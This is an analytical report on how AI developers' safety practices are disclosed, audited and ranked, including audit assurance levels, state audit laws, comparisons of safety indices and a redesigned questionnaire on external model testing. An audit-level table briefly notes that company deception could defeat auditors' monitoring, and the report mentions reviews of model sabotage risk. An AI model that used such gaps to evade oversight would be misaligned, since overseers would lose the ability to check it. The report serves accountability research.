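Companies have reason to leave detail out of published reports, because competitors and hackers can read them too. A company that is being graded may interpret the graded questions generously and neglect the rest, because only those questions affect its grade. Sales staff want to describe a product's benefits and leave out its failures. Lawyers worry that a specific promise could later turn out to be false, so they prefer vague wording or sentences the company has already published.

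A company's wish to score well can conflict with its wish to avoid commitments. Birch would impress graders by writing that outsiders test its models for five weeks, but its lawyers may not want to commit it to five weeks next time. If the question is vague, Birch can get the grade by answering only "yes", which commits it to very little.

The law may do little to discourage this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the policy manager's answer came under this rule, Alder could argue that her reading was reasonable, since the act lets a company pay for its own "independent audit". Her good faith is more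 doubtful because she knew about the other reading, but that would be hard to prove.

A clear definition would leave Alder less room to choose its own interpretation. If the form defined independent testers as those who receive no money from the company, Alder would have to answer no or lie. Lying is riskier than shading the truth, so clearer wording probably makes answers more accurate on the whole, though readers would still have only Alder's word that its answer was true.

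### What vendors tell the agencies that buy from them

Evidence of these pressures comes from the AI FactSheet, a form on which companies describe the AI products they sell to US public agencies. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, designed the form's 23 open-ended questions to help agencies judge whether a product is suitable and safe. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and its reviewers mainly check that the forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate.

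For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked how participants fill in or read the form, what they need to know about a product, and what might encourage vendors to disclose more. They also analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers on four subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), then settled disagreements by discussion. The team presented early findings to vendors and officials at a one-hour workshop during a coalition summit, and used their reactions to inform the final recommendations.

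Vendors were most informative about what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms scored 3 on uses and limits. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. One vendor reported 90 per cent accuracy in "internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not safely compare accuracy figures across products.

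Vendors could also interpret "performance" in their own favour. Several answered with business benefits, such as cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. Buyers may well want to know this, but it doesn't show how often the reports contain mistakes.

The interviews help explain such answers. Participants wanted the same 23 answers to advertise a product, help agencies judge its quality, and start a working relationship. Vendors valued the exposure from the public registry, while agencies often wanted evidence about training data and risks. But the two sides were not always opposed. One official did not care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem, and most vendors supported stricter evaluation, often because it would set their products apart.

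Vendors also had reasons for not answering that had little to do with looking good. Their answers could become public under freedom of information laws and reach competitors. Some had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and could not describe training data they had never seen.

Kuehnert and colleagues did not infer vendors' intentions or accuse them of bad faith. A blank could mean secrecy, ignorance or poor practice, and the forms don't show which. The vendors they interviewed had at most 200 staff and had chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure. The study is therefore good evidence that these pressures exist, but it can't show how strongly they affect a company like OpenAI.

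The researchers advise agencies to treat a completed form as the start of a conversation. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but candid answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Such candour is harder to get for a public ranking, where an imperfect answer lowers the score. The researchers also recommend that the coalition not certify products based on these forms alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trial projects or tests.

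### What an auditor could confirm

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify AI companies' safety claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Suppose Dogwood claims that it always finishes its safety tests before opening a model to all staff. Auditors at each level could check this claim as follows:

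| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dogwood has a written rule, and the documents don't obviously contradict the claim | Staff ignoring the rule |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of test logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Staff followed the rule for the launches examined, and the tested model is the one in use | Problems with other launches, or long-running concealment |
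| 3 (high) | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Staff followed the rule for nearly every launch, including models Dogwood never announced | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The claim is true even if Dogwood has tried hard to deceive the auditors | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

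At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests. These two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, no one had gone beyond level 1. One of the first examples of that level was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The proposal's timeline had level 2 ready by mid-2026 and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027, if large investments began soon.

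Shading doesn't require fraud, so a level 2 audit might expose it. An auditor who read Dogwood's access logs would see that a dozen engineers used the model for three weeks before the tests finished. The auditor would see this whether the company had forgotten the engineers or deliberately left them out.

An accurate audit can still mislead if it covers too little. Alder tests only its most capable model, so an auditor who examined only that model would find nothing wrong. Alder could then advertise the result as if it covered every product. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends assessing the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change, because a company may alter a model or its safeguards within days.

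### Auditors need definitions too

Dogwood's auditor now has all the dates, but whether Dogwood completed its tests "before deployment" still depends on what deployment means. Dogwood passes under the definition in its own framework, while a rival with the same timetable and a stricter definition fails. Both audits would be correct, and a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that Dogwood was more careful. The audits might even make the comparison more misleading, because readers would trust it more.

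*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there are no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. Laws don't yet provide them either. An Illinois act requires an auditor to report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks, describe any "material deviations" and assess the developer's "internal controls". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define internal controls beyond mentioning the senior staff responsible. Two competent auditors could study the same records and disagree about whether three weeks of early access is a material deviation.

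If auditors often disagree, a difference between two companies' audit results could come from the choice of auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving two auditors the same evidence and using how similar their conclusions are as an indicator of audit quality. The Census Bureau's accidental pairs of plant managers provided the same kind of check on survey answers.

An audit can make comparison easier even without agreed criteria. If an auditor publishes the dates of early access, testing and launch, readers can apply their own definition of deployment, which they can't do with a "yes" on a form. A firm that audits several companies can also apply one definition to all of them. And negotiating a definition with a few auditors should be easier than finding out how every employee who fills in a questionnaire understands it.

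Criteria can also be too rigid. If auditors always check the same ten items, companies will work on those items and neglect other risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own tests and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. That freedom helps auditors find dangers in one company, but it makes the results harder to compare with another company's.

### Cost, secrets and who pays

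*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Illinois requires audits only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. That cost could be a serious burden for a start-up, which is a good reason to exempt small companies or accept a lower level from them.

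Delay may hurt large companies more than fees do. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI objects to a proposal for outside reviews every 120 days, arguing that they would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. This would be a real drawback if companies had to wait for a review before each release, but reviewing a model already in use need not delay anything.

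Companies also have legitimate secrets, from their training methods to the weaknesses in their defences. A vendor that won't disclose its methods on a public form might show them to an auditor who has promised secrecy, and companies already share secrets with potential buyers under similar terms. The Illinois act lets developers make auditors work on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The public then has to trust the auditors' conclusions without seeing the evidence. State officials may have to do the same, because DLA Piper finds nothing in the act that explicitly entitles them to an unredacted audit report.

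Payment is a harder problem because an auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of more work, even though Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. Other industries typically limit any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and charged them equally, would get 11 per cent of its fees from each, or 20 per cent if it had only five of them as clients.

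An auditor could reduce its dependence on AI companies by taking on clients outside advanced AI. At levels 3 and 4, the proposal requires someone other than the audited company to pay. It also calls for a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of those who do it badly. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, and a legislature could pay auditors from a similar fund.

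The proposal's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies' models and might gain from a larger market for audits. But if the proposal were meant to sell audits, it would probably include less about what each level can't detect.

### What companies and legislators require so far

Few AI companies have committed to full audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on external audit and review. G42, an Emirati company, got 90 per cent for promising annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic got 75 per cent for a roughly annual review that covered whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they worked. OpenAI got 50 per cent for outside checks of its security and safeguards, without an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and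 xAI got 10 per cent each. Several of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

Illinois is the first US state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York have no such requirement. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the law before. Members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license auditors, and Virginia is studying the idea.

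The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a plan more demanding than the Illinois audit. It would require an annual compliance review and have outside evaluators assess, at least every 120 days, whether a developer's models could cause a catastrophe, whatever the developer's own framework said. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois, while Anthropic supports the Massachusetts plan. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the plan.

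The Massachusetts evaluations would probably be more useful than the Illinois audits for comparing companies. An Illinois auditor mostly checks each developer against its own framework, so two clean reports may describe very different practices. In Massachusetts, every evaluator would have to consider the same harm, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Evaluators might still use different tests and disagree about how likely that harm is.

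The plan may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that in early December negotiators from the two chambers were still discussing the bill that contains it. The House version does not include the plan. If the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse.

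## How answers become scores and rankings

Most readers see a company's answers, policies and audit reports only as a grade or a rank. To produce one, an assessor must choose indicators, decide what a missing answer means, turn words into numbers (coding) and combine the numbers. Each choice can change a company's grade or rank even if its practices stay the same.

Four recent ratings differed in how many companies they covered and what they assessed. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises about matters such as testing and security. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rated 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *The 2025 Foundation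 Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model.

| Rating | Indicators | Scale | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 37 | Letter grades | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| White House commitments | 30 | Yes or no | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Safety frameworks | 65 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Transparency | 100 | Yes or no | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

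All four ratings cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among these companies, OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, second in the AI Safety Index and on safety frameworks, and third on transparency.

### Choosing the indicators

The Future of Life Institute sorts its 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds people), governance, and information sharing. It chose indicators on which it could see meaningful differences between companies. For example, it doesn't grade company spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Reviewers therefore don't have to guess, but a company that spends heavily on this protection gets no credit for it.

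Wang and colleagues had to score security because it was one of the eight commitments the companies had made. They split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House's text. This kept them from adding their own demands, but it also meant using vague phrases such as "protecting children". Security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, though some companies may have kept their defences secret out of caution.

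SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and set the standard well above what AI companies do now. It assesses only companies' safety frameworks, partly because counting research papers and system cards would favour companies that publish a lot. This narrow focus affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas AI Lab Watch, which covers safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. SaferAI found that Meta commits more firmly in its framework to modelling threats and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework has more optional wording.

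The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain, but its reviewers assigned the grades. The reviewers put Google DeepMind (C) just ahead of Meta (C-). Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so the new order could be due to the updates or to the change of graders.

Changing the indicators between editions makes trends hard to interpret. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that transparency declined. Some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. However, only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones, reworked the other 36, made several stricter, and scored a different set of companies.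 The 2025 scores therefore start a new series, as with the Census Bureau's question about AI.

### Deciding what a missing answer means

Four of the nine companies did not answer the AI Safety Index's survey, so the reviewers had to grade them from public evidence. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful.

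Reviewers treated missing information differently. In the governance domain, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F, while Alibaba Cloud, which a reviewer criticised for retaliating against a whistleblower, got a D-. The reviewers may have had good reasons for this order, since the domain also covers matters such as a company's legal structure, but the published grades don't show those reasons.

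Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't reply can lose marks twice. The six domains count equally, so if a reviewer also weighted those ten indicators equally, each would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score. The difference between an A+ (4.3 points) and an F (0) on one indicator would then change the overall score by about 0.07 points. Z.ai answered the survey and came fifth with 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and came sixth with 0.87, so answering could by itself explain why Z.ai ranked higher.

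xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is also hard to interpret. It failed to return the survey for the first time. The institute had also added an indicator on safety incidents, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. Readers can't tell how much of the fall came from xAI's conduct, the new indicator or the missing survey.

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whenever their search found no adequate public evidence that it had kept the promise. They concede that a company might have kept a promise without publishing proof, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. They argue that such prominent public promises deserve public evidence. This is a reasonable standard for accountability, but it means a zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise.

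A company could get zero for security measures it kept secret, but companies that make no audio or image models automatically met the indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images. As a result, the labelling commitment had the highest average score, at 92 per cent, compared with 84 per cent among the eight companies that do make such models.

How one company is scored can noticeably change an average. The study gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The gap equals the effect of scoring Palantir, a software company, at 100 per cent instead of 0 on that commitment. The text lists Palantir among the companies with zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks. Palantir's overall score is 37 per cent in the text and 47 per cent in the table, a difference that moves it from a tie for second-last place to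 tenth.

A company can also score zero because searchers missed something it had published. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index did not submit reports, so the team searched for their disclosures and had an AI agent search separately. For each company, the agent found more relevant information than the team on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found more than the agent on eight. The team then combined the results.

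The same index can give a company a point even when it doesn't have the information requested. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, but it still gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that would know. This rule distinguishes companies that don't know an answer from companies that withhold it, which most questionnaires don't do.

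Scoring an unmentioned practice as zero is least problematic in SaferAI's ratings, which are meant to measure what a framework commits a company to. A framework that doesn't mention audits doesn't commit the company to them. The company might still hire auditors, so SaferAI warns that a company with strong practices and a sparse framework could score too low.

### Turning words into numbers

Two people may score the same evidence differently. Two of the White House study's researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of a company and an indicator, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. Two people who each said yes to half the combinations at random would agree about 50 per cent of the time, so the researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. They attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail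 companies published.

The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score. But the two scorers had disagreed on an average of about seven of the 30 indicators per company, and only three indicators separated the top four companies. OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Settling a few disagreements differently could easily have changed their order.

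Companies and researchers also disagreed about what the promises meant. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, so they credited Meta's publications under public reporting instead. They credited Meta for protecting children because it had partnered with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They had decided to reward constructive steps even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. A stricter team could reasonably have withheld that point.

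Scorers for the transparency index agreed more often, on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 combinations, up from about 85 per cent in both earlier editions. After allowing for chance, they were about three-quarters of the way to perfect agreement. Many of the index's indicators cover a specific fact, such as which company supplied the computers, and scorers can more easily agree on whether a document contains a fact than on whether a company "empowers" its safety team. But high agreement doesn't show that the indicators measure anything important.

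SaferAI gives partial credit, scoring each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). The scale can capture differences that a yes or no would hide, but scorers have to distinguish a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses (25 per cent) from one it "moderately" addresses (50 per cent). One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. Because the reviewers could see the first scores, this process doesn't measure how often independent scorers would agree. Readers can check the scores against the quotations and reasoning that SaferAI published for all 780 of them. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

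The Future of Life Institute's reviewers each read grading sheets and gave every company one letter grade per domain, and could add a brief justification. The sheets described absolute standards for the grades, so reviewers were not meant to grade companies against one another. The sheets also summarised Chinese regulation, to help reviewers judge companies that work under different rules. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed or see which indicator lowered a company's grade.

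### Letting companies dispute their scores

Before publishing the transparency index, the team sent each company its provisional scores and the reasons for them, including companies that had not submitted a report. Companies had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails or met with the team. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 19 indicators, and its score rose by nearly ten points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points.

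Such exchanges serve partly as cognitive interviews, because a company that misunderstood an indicator can find out in time to correct its answer. They also favour companies with staff to spare. Seven companies wrote their own reports and scored considerably higher than the others. The team concludes that its scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. More open companies may also be more willing to take part, so effort probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

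An index like this can reward uninformative answers, and the team admits that earlier editions sometimes did. A company could earn a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation". For the 2025 edition, the team instead asks which capabilities the company specifically trained the model to have.

A more basic objection is that a company earns points for describing its practices even if they are poor. It could get the point for publishing a weak whistleblowing policy, but not for having a strong one that it keeps private. This scoring is appropriate for an index of transparency, but not if readers treat the index as a ranking of safety. IBM scored 95 for transparency but met none of the three red-teaming indicators in the White House study, which used evidence from a year earlier.

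### Weighting and averaging

The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Counting the domains equally still gives the indicators very different weights. If reviewers treat the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four governance indicators makes up about 4 per cent of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators makes up less than 2 per cent. A company's record on handling whistleblowers would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot. This ratio comes from how many indicators each domain happens to have, though it may still be sensible.

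Experts who choose their own weights can judge that one serious failure outweighs several minor strengths, which a fixed formula can't allow for. The institute acknowledges that this freedom makes the panel less consistent. Scores are also hard to compare across domains. Reviewers grade every company in a domain, so a strict reviewer won't necessarily change the order of the companies. But if the reviewers for existential safety are stricter than those for information sharing, existential safety will look weaker across the industry than it is.

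Small differences in grading can decide close rankings. An F is worth 0 points and a D- is worth 0.7. Suppose all seven reviewers graded a domain in which Alibaba Cloud got an F. If one of them had given it a D- instead of an F, its overall score would have risen by 0.7 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.017, probably enough to overtake Z.ai. Letter grades also exaggerate some differences. xAI's 0.65 is an F because it is 0.05 short of a D-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index lists it as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

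The order of averaging also affects rankings. In the White House study, Google met 23 of the 30 indicators and Microsoft 22, so Google ranks higher if every indicator counts equally. But Microsoft leads by 74 per cent to 72 when the study averages each company's scores across the eight commitments. The commitment on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has only two indicators, while public reporting has seven, so averaging by commitment makes each of those two indicators count three and a half times as much as each of the seven. Microsoft met both of the indicators on reporting flaws and Google met one, whereas Google did better on public reporting. Neither method is wrong, but counting indicators equally measures how many specific promises a company has kept, while averaging by commitment measures how well it has done on the average topic.

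SaferAI publishes its scoring weights, so readers can try others. It weights its four areas of risk management equally, which puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by less than a point. Counting risk treatment (the measures a company will take to reduce risk) twice would put Google DeepMind ahead, by 21.8 per cent to 21.

### How one answer can reverse a ranking

Suppose a research group scores Alder and Cedar on six yes-or-no indicators, two on testing and four on governance. It averages the indicators in each domain, then averages the two domains. Both companies test their models internally. Alder has two of the four governance practices and Cedar has three. When asked about independent external testing, Cedar answers "No" and Alder answers "Yes, by a firm we pay". The group has to decide how to code Alder's answer.

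Cedar scores 50 per cent for testing and 75 per cent for governance, an average of 62.5 per cent. Alder scores 50 per cent for governance, and its score for testing depends on the coding:

| How the group codes Alder's answer | Alder's testing score | Alder overall | Cedar overall | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Alder |
| Half credit | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% | Neither |
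| No | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | Cedar |
| Unclear, so left out | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | Alder |

Leaving the answer out helps Alder as much as a yes does, because Alder's testing score then depends entirely on the indicator it clearly meets.

The group doesn't know that Alder and Cedar have the same contract with the same firm. Cedar would lead by 87.5 per cent to 75 if the group counted paid testing as independent for both companies, and by 62.5 per cent to 50 if it counted it for neither. Cedar ranks higher under any rule that treats the two contracts alike. Alder leads only if the group counts Cedar's contract as a no and either counts Alder's as a yes or leaves it out.

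### Why ratings of the same companies disagree

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, the correlation is 0.99. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, and financial reporting has had a century to become standardised.

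The researchers divided the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* is what a rating covers. One agency may count lobbying while another ignores it.
- *Measurement* is how an agency assesses something that others also cover. One may judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- *Weight* is how much each subject counts towards the total.

To separate them, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and gave each company a score in each category from each agency. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall ratings. From these scores and weights, they calculated that measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent.

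Agencies would therefore still disagree about most companies even if they agreed on weights. Agreeing on which subjects to cover would help more, but it would leave the largest source of disagreement in place. The percentages depend partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators, though using categories from an accounting standards body gave consistent results.

The AI ratings differ in all three ways. The AI Safety Index covers military use, while the transparency index leaves it out but covers the water and energy used in training. Both cover whistleblowing, but the transparency index has only one indicator for it, which is whether a company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. The AI Safety Index measures how public the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Its reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for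 enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company.

Nobody has calculated the three shares for AI ratings, and the ratings have so few companies in common that the results would be very imprecise. Berg and colleagues' figures suggest that critics of a safety ranking should usually look at how it measures each practice before arguing about its weights. Weights can still matter, though their average share is 6 per cent, as Google and Microsoft's reversal shows. A small change in weights can swap two companies that are nearly level.

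Berg and colleagues also found that an agency which rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. An agency's overall impression of a company may influence how it scores each category. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where reviewers may grade the same company in several domains. Anthropic led five of the six domains, which might reflect consistently better practices, a favourable general impression, or both. If the institute published each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewer, outsiders could check for a rater effect.

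Agreement between ratings is also weaker evidence when they share sources. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's evidence about safety frameworks, and all four ratings rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. If Alder's website says that independent experts test its models, several raters may give it credit and so agree with one another, though none of them has seen the contract.

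## Rewriting and testing one question about external testing

If a questionnaire had asked for the terms of Alder's contract, raters would not have had to rely on the word "independent" on Alder's website. The Future of Life Institute could replace the disputed words in its question about independent testing with requests for facts that a company can count or document. Nobody has tried the illustrative version below on a company, and a trial would almost certainly change it.

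### Deciding what to measure

The construct is the opportunity outsiders had to find dangerous behaviour in a model, and to tell others about it, before the public could use it. This includes the testers' access, time and freedom to publish. Their skill, their findings and the company's response are outside it and need separate questions. Payment isn't part of the construct either, but the form records it because it affects how far readers trust a tester's findings. Readers can then decide whether a paid tester counts.

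The form also needs a separate entry for each tester. The institute asks for the highest level of access and the longest period that any tester had, so readers can't tell whether the tester with the most access also had the most time. In 2026 OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind reported switching off the safety filters relevant to each tester's subject, so a tester working on cyberattacks may still have run into the filters for biology.

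### The new items

The surveyors write the model's name at the top of the form, so that no company has to guess which model to describe. Four definitions come next, above the questions, where respondents will see them:

- *Outside tester*: any person or organisation other than the company, its staff, its parent and the businesses it controls. A business in which the company owns half or less still counts as outside.
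- *Test*: the tester gave the model inputs, or examined its internal workings, and recorded the results. Leave out advice, reviews of the company's own tests, early access that the tester never used, and bug bounties open to the public.
- *Ordinary work*: anything staff do with the model other than training or testing it.
- *Public release*: the first day on which anyone outside the company could use the model for a purpose other than testing it, including in a limited preview.

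Companies answer items 1 to 7 once for each tester and item 8 once for the model.

| Item | Question | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tester | Who tested the model, and for which dangers? | Everyone who fits the definition, including government institutes that test for free |
| 2. Version | Which version did the tester examine last, and did the company train the model further before release? | Any further training, however minor |
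| 3. Payment | How many US dollars did the company pay the tester, for any work, in the 12 months before public release? | Money owed as well as paid. List free use of the company's models separately |
| 4. Ownership and posts | What percentage of the tester did the company or its parent own, and the reverse? Did anyone hold a post at both? | Any stake, and any director, employee or paid adviser, at any time during the testing |
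| 5. Days of access | On how many working days before public release could the tester use the model? Give the first and last dates | Monday to Friday, including part days. Leave out days when the company suspended access |
| 6. Safeguards removed | Could the tester (a) switch off the filters for its subject, (b) use a version that rarely refuses, (c) read the model's full reasoning, (d) inspect its internal workings, (e) retrain it? | Yes or no to each |
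| 7. Publication | For findings from before release, could the company (a) delay publication, (b) remove text, (c) forbid publication? | What the signed agreement allowed, even if the company never used the power |
| 8. Dates | When did the first employee use the model for ordinary work, when could half of all employees do so, and when was public release? | A date for each, or "never" |

For any item a company may also answer "not recorded" or "withheld", so that readers don't have to guess what a blank means.

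The form specifies the units because the choice of unit can affect respondents' answers. World Bank surveys ask managers how much firms like theirs pay in bribes, and managers can answer with either a percentage of sales or an amount in local currency. Clarke (2024), in *Estimating How Firm Characteristics Affect Corruption Using Enterprise Survey Data*, reports that the answer depends on which unit the manager uses.

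Item 5 counts the days a tester could use the model, because a company may not know which days the tester actually used it. Google DeepMind told the institute that it does not log outside testers' inputs and outputs before release, and OpenAI said that it can avoid retaining them on request, where technically feasible. These arrangements protect testers' methods. The testers could report how many days they worked.

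Alder and Cedar would now give the same answers, including four working days of access, regardless of how each interprets "independent". Birch would report about 25 days and answer yes to 6(d). A reader who distrusts paid testers could discount all three companies' answers equally.

The items still don't measure everything in the construct. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) warns that making a question about a large concept very concrete often makes the answers more reliable without making them more valid. For example, an excellent tester may find more in four days than a poor one would in 25.

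### An interview guide for the items

This guide adapts the U.S. Census Bureau's interview script to the new form. The interview takes about an hour and requires two interviewers, one who knows how outsiders test AI models and one trained in interviewing. Bavdaž and colleagues describe such pairs and advise briefing both interviewers on the script beforehand so that neither biases the interview.

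1. *Opening.* Explain that the form is on trial and the participant is not. Ask what the participant's job is and who completed the company's last safety questionnaire.
2. *Filling in the form.* Ask the participant to complete it for a model that is already public, using the company's own records. Watch without helping, and note which records the participant opens. If the participant would ask a colleague, have them write the actual message.
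3. *Probes.* Go back through the answers with the questions in the table below.
4. *Borderline cases.* Ask whether the participant would list each of these as a tester: a government institute that tested for two days without charge, a consultancy that helped design the company's own tests, and a firm that had early access but ran no tests.
5. *Closing.* Ask how confident the participant is in each answer, which item took longest, who could have answered it better, and what a manager or lawyer would change before sending the form back.

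| Item | Probe | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tester | "Which outsiders did you consider and then leave out?" | The participant left out unpaid testers |
| 2. Version | "What changed in the model after the last outside test?" | The participant describes a change but answered "no further training" |
| 3. Payment | "Where did this figure come from?" | It covers one contract instead of the whole year |
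| 4. Ownership and posts | "Whose shareholdings did you check?" | The participant checked the company's but not its parent's |
| 5. Days of access | "Show me how you counted." | The count includes weekends, or days after release |
| 6. Safeguards removed | "What happened when the tester asked for something dangerous?" | The model refused, but the participant answered yes to (b) |
| 7. Publication | "If the tester had found something embarrassing, what would it have needed before publishing?" | The participant describes the company's habits instead of the agreement |
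| 8. Dates | "Who was the first person to use it for ordinary work?" | Nobody knows, or the answer is a launch date |

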